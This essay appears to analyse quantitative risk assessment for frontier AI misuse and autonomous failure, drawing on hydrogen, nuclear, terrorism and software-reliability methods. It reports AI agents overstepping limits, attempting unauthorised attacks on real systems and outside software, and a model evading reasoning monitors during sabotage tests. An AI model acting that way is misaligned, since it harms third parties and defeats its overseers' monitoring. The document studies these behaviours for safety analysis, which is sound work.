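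Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. OpenAI can use its exception only if it finds that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announces the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

A fixed baseline is clearer, but a developer that keeps to it may fall behind less careful rivals without making the public much safer. A moving baseline avoids this problem but allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose each new model may raise the yearly chance of a disaster by at most 0.1 percentage points. Twenty models that each add 0.05 points would all pass, but together they would raise the chance by one percentage point. Under a hydrogen code, one operator's violation does not allow another to move its cylinders closer to the fence.

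### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI applied these rules when it decided to release GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable publicly available model. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for cyberattack capability, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

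On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reported that internal tests and expert assessments could not rule out that its model Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses in which the model could take actions. A measured capability triggered these safeguards before OpenAI was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold, a cautious rule similar to assuming that a valve fails unless someone has shown that it works.

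OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) described a two-week pause in one type of training for its latest models. OpenAI attributed the pause to the Astra results and a separate incident in which its AI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The new monitoring added about 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covered.

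On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Because some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that researchers had disclosed more recently. Astra far outperformed the company's previous model and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

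This is strong evidence of capability, but OpenAI still had to use judgement. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, while the expert assessments in the announcement cover a browser and an operating system. Success against two difficult targets makes success against others likely, but the framework sets no minimum number.

OpenAI then had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough to release Astra. It considered whether an attacker could misuse the model to cause severe harm, and whether the model could cause such harm through actions that nobody had authorised. For misuse, the company reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for the previous model. For unauthorised actions, it used simulated tasks that gave the model opportunities to cheat, and it added monitoring that can stop a task.

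The refusal rate, like the reliability of a safety valve, describes how well one safeguard works, not how likely an attacker is to fail. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure could be higher or lower. The test requests were deliberately difficult, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that an attacker would also have to get past other safeguards. To estimate the risk, OpenAI would also need to know how many people will try, how often they will get past every safeguard, and how much damage they will do.

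OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that the monitors read. Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break security rules, so the monitors' lower reliability does not show that total risk has risen. A risk assessment would have to account for both changes.

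The steps of the decision used different kinds of evidence:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Define the Critical threshold | A plausible path to severe harm |
| Tighten internal controls on 7 August | Measured capability and expert judgement |
| Designate Astra as Critical on 1 September | Measured capability and expert judgement |
| Choose the safeguards | Possible ways for harm to happen |
| Test the safeguards | Measured performance in tests |
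| Approve the release | A judgement, without a number, that the remaining risk was low enough |

OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced cyberattack abilities, initially to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also stop legitimate work, some of it unrelated to cybersecurity. Tighter safeguards can therefore block more legitimate work, much as longer separation distances take up more land. Without an estimate of how much each safeguard reduces the risk, outsiders cannot tell whether the reduction justifies the disruption to users.

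It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The 2025 framework says that if a model is Critical, the company should "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI paused some of the work on Astra and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It can argue that the rule did not yet apply, because it did not designate the model as Critical until 1 September, after strengthening the safeguards. But its governance framework says that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, and it already could not rule this out for Astra on 7 August.

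In 2025 OpenAI also said that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, when Astra may already have reached that level, OpenAI still described the update as a future step. This is like a hydrogen committee setting the required distance when the cylinders are already in the yard. OpenAI may still have chosen good safeguards, but it had lost the protection of deciding which safeguards were enough before it had a finished model to sell.

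OpenAI says that it estimates the probability of harm from cyberattacks, but its 1 September announcement gives no such figure for Astra. An explicit probability would still have required judgement, but even a range spanning a factor of a hundred would have let outside experts question the assumed number of attackers or reliability of the monitors. They can already examine the capability tests, but those tests are evidence for the Critical label, whereas the decision to release the model depended on the likelihood of harm with the safeguards in place.

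## Misuse: when the accident is somebody's decision

Publishing a hydrogen valve's leak rate has little effect on how often the valve leaks, but an attacker can read the analysis, look for the least protected target and wait for favorable conditions. An estimate of how often people will misuse an AI model therefore has to cover their decisions as well as the model's abilities and the developer's safeguards.

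### Why past attacks are a poor guide

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives several small examples of attackers who undermine an estimate by reacting to it. In one, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker knows the ranking and avoids the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they will probably fail. The attacker therefore chooses the third, and the experts' top two never happen. In another example, an attacker who has no idea what will work copies whatever the defender ranks first, so a random ranking would be as accurate as one from experts.

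Records of past attacks can mislead even if the attacker never sees the analysis. Brown and Cox invent a history of two types of attack, A and B:

| Attackers | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed about twice as often with type B as with type A. Type A has the higher overall success rate only because the elite attackers have mostly used it. A defender who has only the bottom row will conclude that type A is four times as likely to succeed, and will strengthen the defences against it. If this pushes the elite attackers towards type B, more of their attacks will succeed. The 91% comes from eleven attempts, so an analyst would distrust the exact figure, but the defender would be making the same mistake at any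 true rate above 50%.

A long period without an attack is also weaker evidence of a low frequency than a long period without a leak is for a pipe. The rule for equipment with no recorded leaks would put the frequency of a kind of attack not seen in fifty years below about 6% per year. But the rule assumes a constant frequency, so it no longer applies if a new tool lets more people attempt the attack, which is the worry about AI.

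### Older rules for deliberate attacks

Nuclear regulators specify an attacker instead of estimating how often attacks will happen. An American nuclear plant's guards and barriers must be able to defeat the design basis threat, an assault described in the NRC's rules. The public part of the description covers vehicle bombs, cyberattacks, help from an insider, and well-trained, armed intruders who are willing to die. The NRC keeps details such as the number of intruders secret, and it tests the guards with mock assaults.

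The plant has to meet this standard however rare such an assault may be, so the design basis threat is a consequence-only threshold with a chosen attacker in place of a chosen accident. It also contains the same kind of unstated judgement about probability, because somebody decided how many intruders to plan for, and the NRC does not require a private company to hold off a foreign army. The main benefit is that inspectors can test the plant's defences, while the main weakness is that a real attacker may be stronger than the one described or may try something the description leaves out.

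The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had to decide which of many thousands of chemical plants needed the most protection. Its Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which date from 2007, cover sites that hold more than a set quantity of any of 322 chemicals. About 40,000 sites sent in information. By January 2013, DHS considered about 4,400 of them high-risk and had sorted some 3,500 of those into four final tiers.

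DHS intended its risk score to combine the consequences of an attack, the likelihood of an attempt and the likelihood that the attempt would succeed. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Government Accountability Office, 2013) found that the score depended mainly on how many people an attack could kill. The score left out economic damage. It also left out the likelihood of an attempt for the roughly 90% of tiered sites that were assigned to a tier because their chemicals might be stolen, and for the rest it estimated that likelihood from five-year-old data. It treated every site as equally vulnerable, regardless of its fences and guards.

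The officials told GAO that they could not predict where a thief would use a stolen chemical, and that a threat analysis might cost more than it was worth. They ignored companies' answers about vulnerability because companies tended to overstate or understate it, and looked at vulnerability later, when they reviewed each site's security plan. They had good reason to ignore the answers, since a score that gave credit for unverified guards would reward exaggeration. But they did not expect to move a site to a lower tier after it had improved its security, so the ranking gave no credit for prevention, which was also a flaw of EPA's worst-case distance.

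The ranking was still unreliable with likelihood left out. In 2011 DHS corrected wrong data in its model of chemical releases and lowered the tier of about 250 sites, around 100 of which then left the program. DHS accepted GAO's recommendations, and in 2018 GAO reported that DHS had revised how it scored threat, vulnerability and consequence.

DHS had already tried a full probabilistic assessment for bioterrorism, which it completed in 2006 and planned to repeat every two years. At its request, a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the work. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) lists mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, probability models that were more complicated than necessary, and far more detail than the data could support. The committee also objected that the models did not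 treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries. DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations. Adding the missing factors to a consequence-only ranking carries a similar risk, because a factor without data can make the result more complicated but no more accurate.

### Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence

Security analysts often calculate risk with a short formula:

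Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

In the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does. Risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, a persistent critic of the formula, argues in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008) that methods based on it can fail to direct money to where it would reduce risk most.

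One of his objections is that the factors depend on each other. Suppose guards protect a warehouse on half of all days and nobody can get past them, so its average vulnerability is 50%. With a 10% chance of an attack each year, the formula gives a 5% chance of a successful one. But attackers who watch the gate will come only on unguarded days, so the true figure is 10%. A second warehouse with the same threat and a constant vulnerability of 70% has a risk of 7%. The formula therefore ranks the second warehouse as more dangerous, although the first has the higher true risk.

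Another objection concerns what the attacker can find out. In an example from Brown and Cox, an attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30% chance of success against one port, or plan B, which has a 60% chance against another. A successful attack on an undefended port kills a million people. The defender can spend the whole budget on one port and cut the deaths there to 100,000, or split it between the two ports and cut the deaths to 200,000 at each.

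A conventional analysis predicts plan B, so all the protection goes there. This saves an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000), compared with 480,000 for splitting the budget. Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B would work, and switches to plan A if it would not. Protecting only against plan B still saves 540,000 lives, but splitting the budget saves 576,000, because it also helps when the attacker switches.

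For a defender who doesn't know what the attacker can learn, Brown and Cox recommend whichever of these answers has the least bad worst case. If the budget is split, the expected number of deaths never exceeds 144,000. If all the protection is against plan B and the attacker can research both plans, it can reach 342,000. But splitting the budget adds 60,000 expected deaths if the attacker can't research anything.

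Brown and Cox also claim that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, because the attacker sometimes learns that neither would work and gives up. But by their own figures, an attack succeeds 72% of the time in that case, compared with 60% when the attacker can research neither plan.

Cox proposes modelling the attacker's choice directly instead. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes him and his colleagues as saying that the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence with the best outcome. The defender must therefore know what the attacker wants, which may be as hard to estimate as a probability.

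Ezell and four colleagues made a modest claim for the formula in the 2010 paper that Brown and Cox were answering. They called expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk" and argued that every probability reflects what the analyst currently knows, whether it concerns a terrorist or an earthquake. Ezell later objected that toy examples don't prove that the critics' methods would work at full scale. He was right, but one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that the formula is generally reliable.

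The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) calls treating risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence "a philosophically suitable framework". A function need not be a simple product, so this supports dividing the problem into three factors but does not endorse multiplying three average scores. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether an agency with thousands of sites to rank has the resources for that modelling.

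### A model of AI misuse, factor by factor

Recent models of AI misuse divide the risk in a similar way. In its simplest form:

Expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success without AI × uplift × harm per success

Uplift here is the factor by which using an AI system multiplies a person's chance of causing harm. An uplift of 2 means the chance doubles, and an uplift of 1 means the AI makes no difference.

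The number of attempts depends on how many people want to cause the harm and how often each of them tries. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates these two numbers separately. For cyberattacks, the estimates can start from threat intelligence and past cases, but this evidence is uneven because attackers reveal mostly their successes and victims may keep quiet to protect their reputations.

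To estimate an attack's chance of success, Murray and colleagues divide it into steps that must all work. They ask for the chance that each step succeeds if the previous one did, and multiply the answers. An attack with five steps, each with an 80% chance, succeeds about a third of the time. Raising each step's chance to 90%, a seemingly small improvement, brings the total to 59%, which is an uplift of 1.8 times.

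AI can also change the other factors. It may let a group attack more targets, choose richer victims, or attempt attacks the group would otherwise not have tried. Murray and colleagues note that a higher success rate might also attract more attackers. The factors are then correlated, as Cox warned, and an analyst who multiplies the current number of attempts by the future success rate will underestimate the risk.

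Righetti (2025) gives the fullest public risk calculation for biology in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. He considers one scenario, in which an individual or a very small group deliberately causes an epidemic. He compares the present risk with the risk in a future where AI enables a further 10% of science graduates to do the necessary laboratory work and helps with planning. The numbers of attempts in the table below follow from his other figures.

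| Factor | Without this AI help | With it |
|---|---|---|
| People who could do it without being stopped | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Attempts by such people | One in about 130 years | One in about 19 years |
| Chance that an attempt starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

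The central values don't multiply exactly (0.15% of 2.5 million is 3,750), because Righetti ran a simulation over the whole range of each factor. The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because Righetti assumes that specialists, who are already capable, are several times more likely to try than the people AI would newly enable.

The ranges matter more than the central values. Righetti's 90% interval for the yearly chance of an epidemic, given AI help, runs from 0.15% to about 13%, a factor of 85. The comparable factor for the hydrogen store that LaChance and colleagues assessed was about ten. Six experts and five superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, reviewed Righetti's report and gave their own estimates. The median risk in those estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. The reviewers had already seen his figures, so their agreement is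 weaker support than independent estimates would be.

Righetti concludes that the AI scenario would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, because he values the additional expected deaths at about $100 billion a year. But that definition describes the size of a harm, not its average over many years. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would meet it even if the yearly chance were one in a billion, so the comparison doesn't show whether a 1% chance is too high.

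### Asking experts for the numbers

Most of these factors lack adequate records, so researchers ask experts to estimate them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes the method behind the cyber study, notes that the nuclear industry also relies on expert estimates. Each expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the true value lies between the two extremes. The experts then discuss their differences and estimate again. Asking for the extremes as well as a best guess is meant to reduce overconfidence.

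Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one of the study's nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. For each of five levels of difficulty, each expert estimated how ten factors would change if an AI model could solve test problems at that level, which made 50 sets of estimates per round.

The experts agreed much more on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage. Some of their answers were also hard to explain. One expert gave a value for the AI case that was a third of the figure without AI, and seems to have overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

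For the other eight scenarios, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results. The team could compare simulated and human experts on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in places more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

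In the models, the best AI of late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but the risk fell for state-level espionage and ransomware against large companies. Part of that fall is probably an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average even if the central guess stays the same. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that other experts could identify any they dispute.

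A larger panel would help only up to a point. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that experts are scarce, that different groups of them disagree, and that there is no settled way to check human or simulated estimates against real outcomes. Estimating risk is harder in biology than in cybersecurity. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) observes that a cyber panel can consult decades of incident data, while a biology panel has to reason about attacks that have never happened.

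The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters on biological risk. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. Most participants did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

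*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. Their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, not the roughly 1.5% implied by the experts' conditional forecast, even though the survey also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion of damage. The middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The two panels were different, so the lower median doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind, but it does suggest that forecasters may not stick to a risk estimate conditional on a future test result once that result arrives.

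### A laboratory trial of uplift

Uplift is the one factor that researchers can measure by experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked through five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. The trial used a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to have access to leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

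The main outcome was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

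They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helped at all.

Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. People with AI also got further through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the AI models often gave wrong answers on a task requiring precise DNA analysis, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

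To see how this affects a risk estimate, suppose that novices make one serious attempt every ten years, that 1% of attempts would succeed without AI, and that each success would kill 100,000 people. These three figures are invented. Assume also a guideline of 2 × 10⁻³ successful attacks per year.

| Uplift | Successful attacks per year | Expected deaths per year | Within the guideline? |
|---|---|---|---|
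| 0.74 | 0.7 × 10⁻³ | 74 | Yes |
| 1 (no effect) | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 100 | Yes |
| 1.42 | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 142 | Yes |
| 2.62 | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 262 | No |

The developer can't tell from the trial whether its model raises or lowers the risk, and the upper end of the interval fails the guideline. The invented number of attempts matters even more, because every row fails at three attempts every ten years and passes at one every thirty years. A perfect measurement of uplift would not resolve this, because no laboratory trial measures how many people will try.

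The calculation also extrapolates from the trial by applying an uplift for one typical task to a whole attack. For all three core tasks together, the same statistical model estimates an uplift of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The data don't support multiplying the uplift across the three tasks, which would give 1.42³, or about 2.9.

Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, let people work on the tasks separately and simplified some of them, so the success rates don't apply to a real attempt. The trial also used models from mid-2025. Developers have since released far stronger models, and people have had more practice using them. Hong and colleagues say their result may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

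Parry's 77 forecasters had predicted much higher success rates, with medians of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. When 65 of the forecasters learned the result, their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak dropped only from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of them did not change their estimates. When asked to imagine a future trial in which AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, the panel put the outbreak risk at 0.7%. A fivefold uplift for novices thus roughly doubled the estimated total risk, whereas the simple formula would have multiplied it by five. A doubling is about what one would expect if novices' attacks made up a third of the total risk, and skilled attackers and laboratory accidents made up the rest.

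Evidence on newer models is thin. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small paper-based trial in which novices planned work on a dangerous virus, some using a pre-release version of Beam and others using a rival model, Kimi K3. Beam's developer says that, because of the small sample and one extreme result, it "can only conclude" that neither model gives novices material help, but those limitations are reasons to draw no conclusion. A comparison between two AI models also can't show how much either adds to an internet search.

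### Consequence-only limits or rough probabilities

A consequence-only limit on misuse would resemble the design basis threat. The developer or a regulator would specify an attacker, such as a science graduate with a few months and no specialist training, and a harm that this person must not be able to cause with the model's help. Developers' capability thresholds already do part of this. The approach suits deliberate attacks because attackers look for the worst case, whereas a large leak at a hydrogen store is rare partly because nobody is trying to cause one.

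Setting the limit still requires judging which attacker to plan for and how much help is too much, since a rule against any help would also ban textbooks. The limit is also harder to test than a guard force, which can be tested in a mock assault. Hong and colleagues needed about 150 people and eight weeks but could not determine the direction of the effect, and the developers had newer models by the time the study was published.

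Rough probabilities are most useful for comparing safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to assume that AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% per year. It fell to 0.4% with two safeguards: stronger protection against people who trick AI models into answering, and a legal duty on companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Screening happens outside the AI model, so a limit on the model's abilities would not account for it. Even if the 1.25% is wrong, the experts may still be right that screening is worth paying for.

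The case against probabilities is strongest when a developer uses one to justify a release. The estimate depends heavily on the number of attempts, which is the input with the least evidence behind it and which attackers can change at will. Publishing the estimate also creates a risk that doesn't arise with hydrogen, because a detailed list of the attacks a company considers unlikely could help someone choose one. Independent reviewers could examine the details in private while the public sees the total and its range. The NRC similarly keeps parts of the design basis threat secret.

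The better choice depends on the kind of misuse. A limit on risk is at least possible for ransomware and fraud, because they happen often enough to leave records and analysts can correct a poor estimate within a year or two. For an engineered epidemic, a low estimate of the number of attempts is a weak reason to relax a limit, because the first evidence that the estimate was wrong could be the epidemic itself. A regulator would do better to specify the attacker and the harm in advance, and to use the probabilities to choose among safeguards and check that the specified attacker is not absurdly weak or strong.

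## Autonomous failure: when a system has no known failure rate

AI can also cause harm without an attacker. In an autonomous failure, a system causes harm by acting in ways that its developer and user did not intend or authorise. For example, an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, might delete a customer's records while trying to repair an unrelated fault. Because there is no attacker to react to the analysis, an analyst might hope to estimate how often such failures occur, as they would for a leaking valve. Engineers who put ordinary software into aircraft and railway signals hoped to do the same decades ago, but their standards have largely stopped relying on such estimates.

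### Why software gets methods instead of a failure rate

Suppose the shut-off valve in the hydrogen yard has an electronic controller. A relay inside it can wear out at any time, and records from thousands of similar relays show how often that happens. The controller's program doesn't wear out, but it can contain a mistake from the first day. If the programmer forgot that a faulty sensor can report a negative pressure, every controller of that model will fail when it gets such a reading.

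IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety-related electronics, separates random hardware failures from systematic failures. An ILO Encyclopaedia article on an early draft of the standard attributes random hardware failures to physical faults such as wear. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification or design and appear under particular inputs or conditions.

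Random hardware failures have numerical targets at four safety integrity levels (SILs). Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements* gives the target for SIL 4, the strictest level, as 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for equipment that runs continuously. That is about 1 to 9 in 100,000 per year, a range that includes the hydrogen guideline's 2 in 100,000.

For systematic failures, the standard provides tables of techniques for designing and testing software, and it recommends more of them at higher levels. A developer who omits a highly recommended technique has to justify the omission. The standard's guidance volume, IEC (2010), works through calculations of the probability of hardware failure, but its software examples show how to apply the tables. Software can therefore be labelled SIL 4 because it was designed and tested using SIL 4 methods, without anyone having shown that it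 fails less than once in 100 million hours.

DO-178C, the standard that aviation regulators accept for aircraft software, grades the work by the worst effect a failure could have.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 |
| C | Major, with discomfort or possible injuries | 62 |
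| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but someone other than the author must check 30 of level A's objectives, compared with 18 of level B's. Regulators expect catastrophic failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, but meeting level A does not give engineers a software failure rate to use in the aircraft's risk calculation.

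The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, also rates software by how much control the designers give it. It combines this rating with severity in an index from 1, which requires the most work, to 5, which requires none.

| What the software does | Catastrophic hazard | Critical hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Controls hardware with no chance for anyone to intervene | 1 | 1 |
| Controls hardware, but independent safeguards have time to intervene | 1 | 2 |
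| Issues commands that something or someone else must complete | 2 | 3 |
| Gives information that people use in decisions | 3 | 4 |
| Has no effect on safety | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test the software thoroughly for safety, while index 4 requires only safety testing. If a project skips work that index 1 requires, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high.

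AI agents fit this table fairly well. An agent that acts on live systems faster than anyone can stop it belongs in the first row, and one that needs a person's approval for each action belongs in the third. A developer can move an agent down the table without knowing how often it misbehaves.

Both standards resemble consequence-only thresholds because the severity of an accident determines the required work, regardless of how often the accident is expected. Both also have the weakness that nobody can say how much safer level A software is than level B software.

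### How much testing a low failure rate needs

Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* why testing can't supply the missing failure rate. If a program fails at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, engineers running one copy would wait an average of 114,000 years to see a failure, or 114 years if they ran a thousand copies.

As with the hydrogen pipes, a record with no failures gives only an upper bound. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure probability that is compatible with the clean record at 95% confidence:

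(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free record needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 test runs | 300 runs |
| 1 in 10,000 test runs | 30,000 runs |
| 2 in 100,000 per year | 150,000 system-years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years |

A single failure raises the third requirement from 150,000 system-years to about 237,000.

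Butler and Finelli also reject two ways around the problem. One is to extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, which they found still takes too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority output. If two versions each fail independently once in 10,000 runs, both should fail on the same run once in 100 million. But confirming that they are independent at that level takes as much testing as confirming the original claim. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 separately written versions of one program, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

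Prior evidence can replace some of the testing. The simplified formula for updating leak rates is (a + x)/(b + t), where a and b are the failures and system-years credited to the prior, and x and t are the failures and system-years observed since. A prior worth one failure in 49,000 system-years, followed by 1,000 system-years without a failure, gives an estimate of 2 in 100,000 per year. Nearly all the support for this estimate comes from the prior, so the analyst needs a good reason to believe that earlier systems resemble the new one.

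Careful design can provide a more useful prior. Suppose that mathematical proofs and reviews make an analyst 99% sure that a small program has no dangerous fault, but the analyst has no idea how often a fault would cause a failure if there were one. After t years without a failure, the expected failure rate is at most about 0.0037/t per year (0.0037 is roughly 1% divided by 2.718). A fault that caused frequent failures would probably have caused one by then, and a fault that causes them very rarely adds little risk. About 185 failure-free system-years would bring the expected rate below 2 in 100,000 per year.

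This is a good argument for a short program with a complete specification, if the 99% is justified. Developers train AI models instead of writing out their behaviour, so they have no such specification to prove a model against. They also know that their models sometimes act without authorisation.

Specialists disagree about how far to quantify the reliability of ordinary software. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability anyone can justify scientifically is "relatively modest". Ladkin (2005) advises engineers to stop claiming extremely low failure rates that they can't demonstrate. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and warns that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances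 to reduce risk. These positions are compatible, since engineers can still use a modest claim to tell that one design is worse than another.

One advantage AI developers have over aircraft makers is that they can run huge numbers of copies of a system. A million copies of a model running continuously would accumulate 150,000 system-years in about eight weeks. That operating time would support a low failure rate only if the copies faced the same conditions they would face in later use and someone noticed every failure.

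### What tests of AI agents have measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 it ran a simulated hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records that in 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm.

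| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

The runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained activity, and later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind. The 10 runs out of 122 may therefore be closer to two or three separate events. If the runs were independent, the rate would be 8%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 15%, and the 44 clean runs would still allow a rate of up to 7% for the other five models.

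AISI's setup also made the behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete by permitted means. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because such an instruction had not seemed necessary with earlier models. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

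AISI then built a test based on such incidents, using other AI models to simulate the internet so that the agent could not reach a real system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 did so in none.

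Astra did better than Sol in OpenAI's own tests. In one, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks alongside an easier system that they were not supposed to attack. Another checked whether they would work around a warning during office tasks. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks and counted cases of serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without permission. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested whether the models would falsify data in a simulated research project.

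| Unauthorised or dishonest behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed an unrequested attack in AISI's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |
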